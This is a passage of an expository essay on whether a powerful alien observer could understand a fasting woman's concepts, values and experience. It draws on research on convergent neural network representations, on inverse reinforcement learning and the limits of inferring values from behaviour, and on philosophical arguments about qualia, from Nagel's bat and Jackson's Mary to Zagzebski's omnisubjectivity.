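Chomsky later moved closer to Minsky's view. In 2018 he and the linguists Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull suggested that alien languages might be built on the same basic operation as ours. This operation combines two items into a unit that can itself be combined with something else. For example, "the" and "bread" form a phrase that can become part of a longer one. The operation is about as simple as an operation can be, so other minds might well have found it too. Sharing this kind of grammar would help the visitor see how the woman's sentences fit together, but not what the words mean.

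### Whether neural networks converge

These arguments were mostly speculation in 1985, because humans were the only creatures known to have advanced concepts. Researchers can now compare artificial neural networks that were trained separately. A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called a representation, which we can think of as a point in a space with many dimensions. Inputs that the network treats as similar have points that are close together.

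In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues at MIT proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis. It states that as networks become more capable, they converge on the same representation of reality, even if one has learned from pictures and another from text. In one of their tests, a vision model receives 1,024 pictures and a language model receives the matching captions. For each picture, the researchers find the ten other pictures closest to it in the vision model's space. They then find the ten other captions closest to its caption in the language model's space, and count how many belong to the same ten pictures. For two unrelated models, the overlap would be 10/1,023, or about 1 per cent.

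Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that two statistical effects had exaggerated the convergence. Some measures of similarity give higher scores to models that use more numbers for each input, even if their representations are unrelated. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which tends to be higher for larger models because they have more layers to compare. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and counted only the similarity above what the shuffled data produced.

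Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before the correction, one common measure of overall similarity had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's ability. Afterwards, the correlation was 0.45. For the overlap between nearest neighbours, the correlation with ability stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which things are close to which, but not on the overall shape of the space or on exact distances.

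*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) showed that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. The study joined all 1,024 items into a single tree, using the set of links with the shortest total length. This tree depends on the whole collection, and more capable models had more of its links in common, too. The study then gave less credit for a shared link or neighbour if the distance differed between the two models. When a mismatch of 1 per cent was enough to remove almost two-thirds of the credit, the agreement fell to less than 6 per cent of its original level, and the advantage of more capable models faded.

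So separate networks do come to group things in similar ways, which gives Minsky some support. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) lists possible reasons for this convergence, and two of them resemble his arguments. One is that training tends to favour simple representations. The other is that fewer representations work well for many tasks than for one, so systems with broad abilities have fewer options.

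The models' agreement is much weaker evidence about aliens, because all these models learned from pictures and text that humans produced, and they may agree partly for that reason. An alien would have learned from a different world. Agreement on what belongs together is also only a small part of interpretation. Two models might both place a picture of bread near pictures of other food, but that wouldn't explain why the woman isn't eating it.

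*Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026), which looks for a common geometry in recordings of brain activity, notes that earlier studies found the structure of neural responses to be partly preserved from one person to another. People understand each other despite this partial match, so interpretation evidently doesn't require identical representations.

### Concepts in AI systems that humans lack

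Models could agree with each other and still use concepts that no human has. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) call these xeno-representations, from the Greek word for "strange", and define them as distinctions that a model represents and uses but for which humans have no adequate concept.

Pierucci and colleagues first argue that there is plenty of room for such distinctions. If a network has N possible internal states, there are 2^N ways to divide the states into two groups. With 100 states, that is about 10^30, far more than anyone could describe. But almost all of these divisions are arbitrary, and the network makes no use of them. The calculation gives no reason to think that any real network has concepts we lack, and Pierucci and colleagues agree that only experiments can settle whether any does.

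They also explain why researchers keep finding familiar concepts inside models, such as truthfulness or refusal. Most methods begin with a human concept and search the model for it, so they would miss any other kind. Pierucci and colleagues propose looking first for an internal pattern that appears reliably and that changes the model's behaviour when researchers alter it. If nobody could then find a stable description of it in words, the pattern would be a candidate for a concept that humans don't have.

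Humans might still be able to learn a candidate of this kind. Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue, and English speakers easily understand the difference once someone explains it. A more impressive example comes from a 2025 study by Lisa Schut and colleagues of AlphaZero, a program that had taught itself to play chess far better than any human. The researchers extracted concepts from the program that didn't appear in human games, and showed four grandmasters positions that illustrated them. All four got better at finding AlphaZero's moves in new positions. This was a small test, but it suggests that humans can learn some concepts that are new to humans.

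All this research concerns what humans can understand about machines, but to interpret the woman, the visitor needs concepts that she has and it lacks. Pierucci and colleagues take no position on whether a model can represent every distinction that humans make. An observer might have thousands of concepts that no human could follow and still have no concept of a fast. The grandmasters' progress gives some reason to think that the visitor could acquire the concept, but the grandmasters wanted to learn and had a teacher who chose examples for them.

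## Values: inferring what another being wants

A visitor that had learned what a fast is could still be wrong about what the woman wants. Suppose that on the tenth day, at four in the afternoon, she eats the bread. She may care less about the fast than she seemed to, or she may care as much as ever and have given in to hunger. Her behaviour depends on both what she values and how well she pursues it, and the visitor sees only the behaviour. To help her, it would need to know which explanation is right before deciding whether to leave more bread on the table or take the bread away.

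### Working backwards from behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a programmer gives an agent a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and the agent learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, infers the reward function from behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a project that applied this method to 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh things like traffic, hills and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

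Even a perfectly rational agent's behaviour fits more than one reward function. Doubling every reward changes nothing, but that is harmless because the agent still ranks its options in the same order. Another ambiguity causes more trouble. If r(s,a) is the reward for action a in situation s, we can replace it with

r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + β Σ h(s′) p(s′|s,a) − h(s)

where p gives the probability of each next situation s′, β is the weight the agent gives to the next step compared with this one, and h is any function at all. The agent will behave exactly as before, because whatever it gains by entering a situation it pays back on leaving.

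For example, suppose the woman walks to a neighbour's house every sunset to eat. The visitor might conclude that she values only the meal, or that she also enjoys setting out for the house and equally dislikes setting out for home. (We can ignore β over such a short time.) The two theories make the same predictions as long as every walk there leads to a walk back. But if a flood turned her back at her own gate each time, the second theory would predict that she would keep setting out all evening because she enjoys it.

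The visitor can learn more by watching her in different circumstances. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that two environments are enough to determine the rewards, up to a constant, if the environments differ sufficiently in how actions lead to outcomes. This favours a powerful observer, which can create new circumstances instead of waiting for them.

Certain kinds of mistake also help an observer infer what someone wants. Many researchers assume that people are Boltzmann-rational, meaning that the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value. Under this assumption, if the woman refuses bread 90 per cent of the time, refusing is worth ln 9, or about 2.2 units, more to her than eating. If she refuses 99 per cent of the time, the difference is about 4.6 units. A perfect agent would refuse every time in both cases, so an observer couldn't tell them apart. Skalse and Abate (2024), in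 *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, point out that an observer who correctly assumes Boltzmann rationality will find a reward function that ranks all policies in the same order as the true one.

All these methods require the observer to know already how the subject turns values into actions.

### Any values fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could infer without that knowledge. They assume the observer otherwise knows everything about the environment and the woman's whole policy π, including what she would do in situations that never come up. The observer can therefore predict her perfectly and would learn nothing from watching her further.

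The observer wants to explain this policy with a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is whatever turns values into behaviour, so it includes all her reasoning, biases and weaknesses. A pair (p, R) is compatible with her behaviour if p(R) = π.

Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that produces π whatever the reward function is. Suppose the visitor suggests that the woman cares only about counting pigeons. Her fasting is compatible with that goal if her planner is so bad at getting pigeons counted that it produces fasting instead.

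Three extreme explanations fit everything she does:

- She has no values. Her reward function is zero everywhere, and her planner simply produces her behaviour, so she fasts in the way that a river runs downhill.
- She pursues her values perfectly. Her reward function gives 1 to whatever she actually does in each situation and 0 to everything else, and her planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. She wanted to give in on the tenth day, and if she burns her tongue on the soup, she wanted that too.
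- She defeats herself perfectly. Her reward function gives −1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, and her planner picks the worst action available. She hates fasting and can't stand her family, and she gets everything wrong.

A flood or an artificial dusk won't help the visitor choose between these, because they all correctly predict what she does in every flood and every dusk. The visitor can't identify her values from her behaviour, however much of it the visitor sees.

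This would be a serious problem for a visitor that wanted to help her. Regret is the gap between how well things go, by her values, and how well they could have gone. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that whatever the visitor does, its regret is at least half the largest possible under some reward function. The visitor can't rule out that reward function, because every reward function is compatible with her behaviour.

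### Why the simplest explanation is no better

Scientists regularly face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. The standard measure of simplicity here is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output. We might hope the absurd explanations are more complicated than the true one.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the visitor can't use simplicity to work out whether the woman loves her family or hates them. Applying the planner in any compatible pair to its reward function gives her policy, and this takes only a short extra piece of program, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. But we can also build each of the absurd pairs from the policy with a short extra piece of program, such as "give 1 to whatever the policy does", so they are about as simple as any explanation can be. Similarly, we can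 turn the true explanation into its opposite by putting minus signs in front of the planner and the reward function.

They also conjecture that the true explanation is more complicated than the absurd ones, because it has to include which of her actions are mistakes and how bad they are. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. To describe someone's values fully, you would have to work out exactly how much of each price was error.

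The conjecture may be wrong, because the shortest program for the woman's behaviour might work by calculating what she values and how she pursues it, much as the shortest description of the planets' paths uses the law of gravity. Even then, the true explanation would be at best slightly shorter than the absurd ones, which are never much longer than the shortest program.

This argument doesn't ruin physics for a physicist who only wants predictions. The physicist could also add pairs of minus signs that cancel out, but can ignore them because they change no prediction. The visitor can't ignore them, because it wants to know the sign of her values, which the predictions don't determine.

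A program's length also depends on the language it is written in. We could invent a language in which the true account of a human's values is the single character "0" and every rival account is enormously long. Switching between two languages changes all lengths by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be as large as we like, depending on the languages. Armstrong and Mindermann's results apply to languages that can briefly express a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign or picking the largest number, as ordinary programming languages can.

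A language that could describe human values briefly would already have a lot of information about humans built into it. Our brains may be a bit like that, since the idea that someone is ashamed of having given in seems simple to us. A visitor's brain would more likely make its own species' motives seem simple. Minsky's hope that all minds will find the same few simple ideas doesn't help, because here the simple ideas include the absurd ones.

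Other measures of simplicity do not work any better. The results still hold if running time is counted as well as program length. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complicated would exclude the three extreme explanations, but not mixtures of them, such as one in which the woman has no values before noon and pursues her values perfectly afterwards.

### Christiano's easy problem

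The AI researcher Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion in 2015 without a theorem. In what he called the easy goal inference problem, an observer has unlimited computing power and a table of what a human would do after any sequence of observations. It only has to find a reasonable approximation to what the human wants. Christiano thought that even this problem was wide open.

His reason was that more accurate prediction leads only to better imitation. An observer with a perfect model of the woman could do exactly what she would do, including giving in at four o'clock. To serve her values better than she does, it would need to know which parts of her behaviour to leave out. Machine learning normally improves a model by checking its predictions, but those checks can't establish whether the model has correctly separated her aims from her errors.

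Christiano accepted that the problem is manageable in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, where people are nearly rational and make simple mistakes. The Google Maps project is one such case. He doubted that the same approach would work for designing a city. Unlike Armstrong and Mindermann, he did not claim to have proved anything impossible. He thought cognitive science might one day yield an answer, but that it was more likely to show the question was badly defined.

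### Assumptions that humans share

People nevertheless judge what others want all the time, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that humans must share assumptions about which desires are likely and what counts as acting sensibly. They call these normative assumptions. Davidson's principle of charity could serve as one.

Even a weak assumption can exclude many explanations of a person's behavior. In the comments on Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, a reader described picking up a knife in the kitchen and making a sandwich instead of stabbing themselves. Anyone who assumes this choice was sensible can rule out that the reader was acting against their own values or had none. Armstrong replied that rejecting a few absurd explanations is easy, but a vast number of others remain, many of them simpler than the truth. The reader answered that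 each such test removes a large share of them.

Common sense does quickly rule out the wildest explanations, as the reader says, but the explanation that people always do exactly what they want still passes the knife test. To decide whether the woman wanted to give in, the visitor needs a much more detailed account of how humans make mistakes, and small errors in it can matter a great deal.

Skalse and Abate proved that, for a wide class of models, any error about how much a person discounts the future, however small, can lead an observer to infer a reward function that has almost nothing in common with the true one. Suppose a woman's discount rate is exactly 10 per cent a year, so that repaying £1,100,000 in a year feels to her like repaying £1,000,000 now. Borrowing £1,000,000 on those terms is neither good nor bad for her, so she might accept the loan because the bank gives her a free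 pen. An observer that put her rate at 9 per cent would calculate that the loan costs her about £9,174 and conclude that she values the pen at more than that. The same is true of errors about the effects of a person's actions. These are worst cases, and an observer that could exclude strange reward functions in advance might avoid them. An observer can also safely misjudge how noisy a Boltzmann-rational person's choices are.

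Even the right model of how an agent makes decisions may not be enough to infer what it wants. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, study agents whose preferences change over time, as human preferences often do. In their example, buying a gym membership is worth −1 point, exercising is worth −16 and the benefits are worth 30. The agent divides the value of anything one step away by 2 and anything two steps away by 3. Before buying, it values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the plan looks worthwhile. Once it has the membership, it values exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so it goes home without exercising.

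An agent that foresaw this would never buy the membership, so it would behave just like one that didn't care about fitness. Skalse and Abate prove that, in general, you can't work out which policy would be best for agents like these from their behaviour alone.

People may also still be finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers an observer watching someone who learns from experience, such as a film viewer trying different genres. If the observer assumes only that the viewer's average shortfall from the best choice shrinks towards zero, it can do well at identifying the favourite by guessing whatever the viewer chose last. But no method is guaranteed to learn how much the viewer likes the other genres from that assumption alone. The observer can learn this if it makes the stronger assumption that the viewer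 is Boltzmann-rational and that the viewer's estimates of how much they like each genre approach the truth.

Beliefs add another unknown. By Rawat and Rust's count, describing a policy for 20 situations and 5 actions takes 80 independent numbers, while describing the values and beliefs behind it takes 2,081. Researchers can infer beliefs if they assume values, or values if they assume beliefs. In a study of professional tennis players, researchers assumed that servers want to win the game, which let them estimate what the players believed about their serves. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) likewise treats an agent's whole model of the world as only partly revealed by its behaviour.

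A visitor from another star would lack our assumptions but could learn them by studying how we judge one another. If it read enough novels and court records, it could predict whether most people would call the woman's lapse a weakness or a change of heart. It would then have replaced the question of what she wants with the question of what humans would say she wants, which evidence can answer. It would also inherit our disagreements. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

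### Looking inside the brain

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who holds a full house. Her opponent, Bob, can beat her only if he has the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he is playing very confidently. Alice stays in the hand. She may want money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and be taking his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. These opposite aims lead to the same action, but a powerful observer might hope to tell them apart by examining her brain.

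If Alice were a computer program, we could look at how she decides. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and stays in if it is above a half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and stays in if it is below a half. Seeing which version she runs would give us evidence that her action alone doesn't, so the theorem about policies doesn't settle whether an observer with a brain scanner would fail to infer what she wants.

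But we can read the program only because its variables have names like "chance of winning", and neurons have no such names. Armstrong's post describes an even simpler agent whose whole program we know. It presses one button until somebody operates a switch, and then it presses a second button. We can't tell from the program whether the agent likes the first button and the switch forces it to stop, it likes the second and the switch sets it free, or the switch changes what it likes.

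Human brains may also contain several things that could count as values. Butlin (2021), in *AI alignment and human reward*, notes that people have various kinds of desires and preferences, and perhaps reward functions as well if our brains use reinforcement learning. A scanner might find one signal that rises when the woman smells bread and another that rises when she thinks of keeping the fast. Power helps more with this reply than with any other because it could provide a perfect scanner, but the signals wouldn't come labeled, so the visitor would still have to decide which one mattered more to its question.

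### Evolution

An observer might try to get the labels from our evolutionary history. A reader of Armstrong's post suggests asking whether operating the switch reduces the agent's evolutionary fitness. If it does, the switch has probably damaged the agent, and we should treat the agent's earlier behaviour as the better guide to what it wants.

This is sensible advice for deciding whether an eye or a kidney is working properly. It is less reliable for values, because what people value differs from what evolution selected for. Christiano writes that if we ask what the human brain is optimising, the most likely principled answer is something like reproductive success, and that this isn't the answer we are looking for. A woman who uses contraception, for example, isn't mistaken about what she wants.

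A comment on *Reward learning summary* proposes using evolution to judge planners instead, giving more weight to those that do well on average across many reward functions, since creatures with such planners are more likely to exist. This would count heavily against self-defeating planners and those that ignore values altogether. But a perfect planner has the best possible average, so the method would favour the view that the woman never makes mistakes. To avoid this, the observer would have to estimate how demanding good planning is for a brain, which Armstrong and Mindermann consider extremely difficult in practice.

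An alien could learn a lot about human evolution from fossils and DNA. It might learn why humans get hungry and why they care what their neighbours think, but it would still have to find out how much a particular person cares about food or her neighbours' opinions.

### Asking her

The visitor could also ask the woman whether she wanted to give in. Her answer would be very useful if the visitor could translate it and assumed that she was sincere and knew what she wanted. But the theorem also applies to her answer, because speaking is behaviour. Under the self-defeating explanation, she says she loves her family because saying so is the worst thing she could do.

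More plausible doubts about testimony have practical consequences. Companies train AI systems on people's stated preferences between possible responses. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) point out that this always involves a model of how people produce those statements. If the model is poor, the system may learn the wrong reward function. They tested whether researchers could instead influence people to state preferences that fit the model. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's accounts of their values can also change with the order of the questions.

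Some answers still deserve a lot of confidence. For example, in the discussion of *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, a commenter insists that they prefer a happy and meaningful life to one of pure agony, and that anyone who denies this is factually wrong. The theorem shows only that behaviour and simplicity can't establish such facts without further assumptions, not that the facts don't exist.

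Other questions may have no answer yet. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) challenges the idea that a reward function can represent everything a person values, partly because some values may have no common scale and because people construct many of their preferences as they go. The woman has probably never considered what she would do if someone darkened the sky at three in the afternoon. If the visitor asked her, she might have to decide on the spot, and her answer could depend on the wording.

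## Experience: knowing what it is like to be someone else

A visitor could find out how much the woman cares about her fast and have no idea what her hunger feels like. Philosophers have long argued about whether someone who knew every physical fact about a creature would also know what its experience is like. Most of them wanted to test physicalism, the view that everything about the mind is physical. But even if physicalism is true, a powerful observer might not know what another creature's experience is like, so whether it would know is a separate question.

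### Nagel's bat and Jackson's Mary

In *What is it like to be a bat?*, Nagel (1974) wrote that believing bats have experience means believing there is something it is like to be a bat. He chose bats because they are close enough to us that few people doubt they have experiences, but they perceive the world partly by sonar, which is unlike any human sense. Physical science describes things in terms that creatures with very different senses could understand, but Nagel argued that we can understand a bat's experience only from the bat's point of view, so a complete account of its body would not tell us what its experience is like.

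The same argument applies to creatures studying us. In the magazine Skeptic, the philosopher Colin McGinn imagines a bat philosopher called Tim Nigel, who concludes that a bat could grasp how a human brain works but not what human experience is like.

*Epiphenomenal qualia* (Jackson, 1982) makes the argument with a human observer. Mary is a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black and white room, learning from a black and white television. She knows every physical fact about what happens when people see ripe tomatoes or the sky. When she leaves the room and sees colours for the first time, it seems obvious that she learns something. Jackson concluded that physical science leaves out some facts about experience, and his reasoning became known as the knowledge argument. He later changed his mind and accepted physicalism.

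### BonJour's Martian

If Mary learns a new fact, it is surprisingly hard to say what the fact is. In *What Is It Like to Be a Human (Instead of a Bat)?*, BonJour tries to solve this problem by imagining a Martian scientist who has no eyes, but whose other senses and reasoning are good enough to discover any physical fact. The Martian studies a human who looks first at a freshly mown lawn and later at a newly painted fire engine, and it records everything that happens in the human's brain.

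BonJour then gives the Martian as much help as he can. It already knows what green and red are like, perhaps because it experiences colours when it senses music. God whispers to it that the human had one of these two experiences on each occasion, but not which came first. The Martian has even found the two brain states that are identical to the experiences if physicalism is true. Only two theories are left. Either the lawn produced the experience of green and the fire engine the experience of red, or it was the other way round. The argument then runs as follows:

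1. One of these theories is true and the other is false, because it is simply a fact about the human which experience the lawn produced.
2. The Martian knows every physical fact about the human, including what causes each brain state and what each brain state causes.
3. If physicalism is true, those are all the facts there are about the human's experiences. They must therefore logically imply the true theory, and the Martian should not have to guess.
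4. They could imply it only if neuroscience already used the concept of green as we experience it, or if we could define that concept in neuroscientific terms.
5. Neuroscience does not use the concept, and nobody has offered a plausible definition.
6. The Martian's knowledge therefore fits both theories, so there is a fact it doesn't know, and physicalism is false.

The Martian is missing a single bit of information. If BonJour is right, no further study of the human's brain would supply it.

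BonJour admits that he can't prove a definition is impossible, and the Martian might not need one. Colours resemble each other in a complicated pattern. Suppose there are more distinguishable shades between red and blue than between green and blue, both in the Martian's experience and among the states of the human's brain. Only one of the two theories would then match the patterns correctly, much as an irregular coastline shows which way up to hold a map. If the pattern were perfectly symmetrical, the Martian couldn't use it to choose between the theories.

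BonJour could answer that the Martian is now assuming that similar brain states go with similar experiences, which the physical facts don't logically imply. That would be a good defence of his case against physicalism, which depends on whether the Martian can deduce the answer. But we don't normally require a deduction before we say that somebody knows something. An observer that could infer the answer with 99 per cent confidence would have most of what it wanted, but it would need to have experienced the colours already, and a real visitor might not have.

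BonJour thinks the same argument shows that the Martian couldn't tell whether someone was thinking about dogs or radishes. This is less convincing as a limit on what an observer could know, because he lets the Martian use only facts about what is inside the person's head. A real observer could also notice that the person had just picked up a dog lead and whistled.

He also argues that the Martian couldn't know that humans are conscious at all. It might sort our brain states into those we can report and those that control things like heartbeat, but it could only conjecture that the reportable ones involve consciousness. If so, the visitor could recognise that the woman perceives and decides without knowing that she feels anything.

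The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey, by contrast, writes in *Thinking About Feeling* that a Martian with the right theory of consciousness could discover everything we learn from having sensations, even if it had no organ for smelling a rose. It wouldn't have the sensations itself, just as working out that water is H₂O doesn't make anyone wet. Nobody has such a theory yet, so the example illustrates what physicalists can hope for without showing that they will achieve it.

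### Feigl's Martian

In *The "Mental" and the "Physical"*, Feigl (1967, first published 1958) describes a Martian with a different gap in its knowledge. The Martian feels no compassion or piety, and it watches people commemorate the armistice, an example Feigl borrowed from the astronomer Arthur Eddington. Feigl supposes that, like Dennett's Martians, it can predict everything the people do and say.

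According to Feigl, this Martian lacks only acquaintance with the feelings, and so couldn't name them correctly if it ever had them. A psychiatrist who has never been manic can get some idea of mania by extrapolating from ordinary high spirits, but the Martian has nothing to extrapolate from.

Feigl thought that knowing what an experience is like mattered little to science. He argued that someone born deaf and blind could in principle work out all of astronomy, and even the psychology of music, with instruments that turned light and sound into something they could touch. Having had an experience helps us guess more quickly what other people feel, but we still have to test the guess against their behaviour. Our own experience can also mislead us. An extreme extrovert trying to understand an introvert may have to reverse their first impressions.

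Feigl's Martian has never had the feelings that people have at the ceremony, while BonJour's has had both experiences but doesn't know which one the human is having. A visitor that lives on starlight could have both problems with the woman's hunger, and a reply that deals with one may not help with the other.

### Three replies

The philosopher Paul Churchland replied to Jackson in *Reduction, Qualia, and the Direct Introspection of Brain States* (1985). According to BonJour, one of his suggestions was that Mary might work out what red is like before she leaves her room. She could learn to describe her own experiences in the terms of a completed neuroscience, then imagine what it would be like to be in the brain state of somebody looking at a tomato.

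This doesn't help BonJour's Martian, which can already imagine both colours. It might help the starlight visitor if the visitor has some feeling a little like hunger, perhaps when dust blocks its light for a month. The visitor could find out what happens inside itself as that feeling gets stronger, compare this with what happens in the woman's body, and try to imagine the difference. We can imagine a shade of blue we have never seen in a similar way if we have seen the shades on either side. But because the visitor has never felt hunger, it couldn't check whether it had imagined the right thing.

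David Lewis argued that Mary gains abilities, not facts. She becomes able to recognise, remember and imagine red, which she could not have learned from a book, just as nobody learns to ride a bicycle from one. Lewis's account describes well what Feigl's Martian lacks, but it fits BonJour's Martian badly. That Martian can already recognise, remember and imagine both colours, and still doesn't know which one the human saw when looking at the lawn.

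A defender of Lewis could deny that there is anything more for the Martian to know. On this view, an experience is green because of its role in a creature, such as being what grass normally causes and what leads people to say "green", and the Martian knows all about those roles. But it would then be wrong to assume that music could cause in a Martian the same experience that grass causes in a human. BonJour considers a related view of Lewis's too implausible to need an answer, and many people would agree that the colour itself is more than the role.

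The remaining reply is that Mary comes to think of a fact she already knew through a new concept. People once talked about the morning star and the evening star without realising that both were Venus. Similarly, the name of a brain state and the words "experience of green" might refer to the same thing, which the Martian knows by its scientific name but can't recognise by the other. Closer To Truth's *Feigl's Double Knowledge of Raw Feels* describes an early form of this idea, in which introspection and neuroscience are two ways of knowing the same event.

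BonJour objects that "morning star" and "evening star" pick out Venus by when it appears, an accidental feature. He thinks our concept of green and a neuroscientific description each capture what the thing is in itself. If nobody could see how two such descriptions were connected, they must describe two properties, or two aspects of one property, and the Martian would still be ignorant of one aspect. His argument depends on whether neuroscience describes what a brain state is in itself. It may describe only what the state does and how its parts are arranged, in which case the comparison with Venus would be closer than BonJour allows.

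Whether or not physicalism is true, most of these replies leave the Martian lacking something. On Lewis's account, Feigl's Martian lacks an ability. If the same fact has two descriptions, BonJour's Martian can't connect them. *Saving Physicalism From The Martians*, a 2002 reply to BonJour, holds that some physical facts are subjective, meaning you can know them only by having the experience. The essay defends this by counting as physical anything that can cause, or be caused by, an obviously physical thing such as a fire hydrant. That makes physicalism too easy to defend, since a ghost that could knock over a hydrant would also count as physical. But even if this defence saves physicalism, it concedes that the Martian doesn't know which colour the human experienced.

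Only a view like Humphrey's, or the view that green is nothing more than a functional role, gives the Martian everything it wanted. A proof of physicalism would therefore be of little help to an observer. It would show that the woman's hunger is a physical event, but the observer might still not know what the hunger is like.

### What a god would have to know

The limiting case is a god that knows everything. In *Omnisubjectivity*, Zagzebski argues that such a god must know more than which propositions are true. Everyone agrees that Mary's state of mind changes when she leaves her room, even if they disagree about whether she learns a fact. An omniscient god must know how the two states differ, and Zagzebski thinks the only way to tell them apart is to have them, at least in imagination.

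Her other example comes from the philosopher John Perry. A shopper sees a woman in a mirror trailing sugar through a supermarket while people stare. Then she realises that she is the woman, feels embarrassed and stops to clean up. The bystanders already knew who was making the mess, but none of them could have thought of it as "I am making a mess". A god that couldn't take the shopper's point of view would miss the difference between their knowledge and hers.

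Zagzebski uses empathy to explain how a god could know what it is like to be someone else. Suppose your friend's mother has died after years of quarrels, and your friend feels grief mixed with anger and guilt. To empathise, you have to imagine being your friend, not how you would feel if your own mother died, while remaining aware that your grief is a copy of your friend's. God would empathise perfectly with every conscious state of every creature. Zagzebski adds that a copy of a feeling is itself a feeling, but a copy of a judgment is not a judgment. God could therefore feel the woman's hunger and know what it is like to hold her beliefs without sharing the false ones.

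Green (2026), in *Omnisubjectivity, counteractuals, and relating perfectly to subjectivity*, objects that imagination works the same way whether or not anyone is having the imagined experience. He describes a father who sees his daughter break her arm and a mother who hears about it by phone and imagines it. The mother could have imagined the same fall the day before it happened. Even a perfect imagination would give God only a perfect replica of the child's pain, just as visiting a perfect replica of Notre Dame is not visiting Notre Dame. Another worry is that God would have to experience a paedophile's feelings.

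Green proposes that God perceives each creature's state directly and recognises it as a partial reflection of something in God's own life, which God knows by introspection. Like Aquinas's argument that God knows creatures by knowing himself, this proposal doesn't help an ordinary observer, because there is no reason to think that human hunger reflects anything in the life of a being from another star.

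Zagzebski no longer thinks her empathy model is enough. In *Divine Consciousness of Human Consciousness* (2025), she argues that the person having an experience is part of the experience. What it is like for you to taste chocolate therefore differs from what it is like for anyone else, even if the taste is identical. A copy of your experience in another mind would leave you out. The only option she sees left is that God and the creature are jointly a single subject of the creature's experience, though she says she is not yet willing to endorse it.

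If she is right, no separate observer, however powerful, could ever know completely what the woman's hunger is like. Even the woman's sister, fasting beside her, could not, so the visitor might reasonably settle for understanding the woman as well as her sister does.

Power might even make some experiences harder to know. Yujin Nagasawa examines an argument that an all-powerful God could never have been afraid, and so can't fully understand fear. Meixner (2008), in a review of Nagasawa's *God and Phenomenal Consciousness*, points out that this argument relies on the same assumption as the story of Mary, that someone who hasn't had an experience can't learn what it is like in any other way. A visitor that nothing could harm might have the same trouble understanding human fear. Still, feeling fear may not require being in danger. Zagzebski discusses the philosopher Robert Adams's suggestion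 that God could have our feeling of fear without being afraid, because God knows the future.

Nagasawa replies to Jackson that Mary could not have learned every physical fact from books and television. According to Meixner, Nagasawa thinks that a being who knew every physical fact would know everything, but that no theory could communicate all those facts, so the being would need extraordinary powers to intuit the rest. This would also undermine BonJour's assumption that the Martian's science gives it every physical fact. Meixner objects that the knowledge argument requires only that someone like Mary be possible, and that Nagasawa hasn't shown she is impossible. If Nagasawa is right, an observer could keep getting better at ordinary science without gaining experiential knowledge, because that would require a different way of knowing.

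### Changing oneself to find out

The most practical way to learn what an experience is like is to have it. Jackson imagines a man called Fred who sees a colour that nobody else can see. Scientists learn everything about his eyes and brain without learning what seeing the colour is like. After Fred dies, surgeons transplant his optical system into someone else, and Jackson expects people to say that at last they will know what it is like.

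Surgery of this kind would be much easier for an observer with great power over matter. BonJour's Martian could connect itself to a copy of a human visual system, look at the lawn, and see whether it was the colour the Martian knew from music as green. The Martian would have to assume that the same machinery produces the same experience in a Martian as in a human. That seems reasonable, but the experiment can't confirm it, because the Martian observes only its own experience. The Martian would also have to keep its memory of the musical colours, or it would have nothing to compare the lawn with.

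Hunger would take more rebuilding than colour. The visitor could give itself a stomach and the parts of a brain that respond to an empty one, and it would then feel something. But the woman's hunger at four in the afternoon also involves knowing that it will end at sunset, believing that God asked for it, and remembering other years. Adding all of this would replace more and more of the visitor. At the extreme it would become a second copy of the woman, and that copy would not know about the visitor or be wondering what human hunger is like.

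If the visitor stops short of that, it will know that it is only trying hunger out and can switch it off. Being unable to do so may be a large part of what hunger is like for the woman. Zagzebski's god avoids the problem by having the woman's complete perspective and its own at the same time. We don't know whether a finite mind could do that without one perspective distorting the other.

The visitor could instead become fully human for a day and then change back. Afterwards it might be able to report, for example, that "the last quarter of an hour was the worst", but the woman could have told it that. If Lewis is right about what experience teaches, the visitor would need to keep the ability to imagine the hunger, which it might lose along with the human parts of its brain. It could keep those parts and switch them on when it wanted a reminder. But if they ran as a separate mind, like a copy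 of the woman running on a computer, the visitor might be no closer to knowing how the hunger feels than before.

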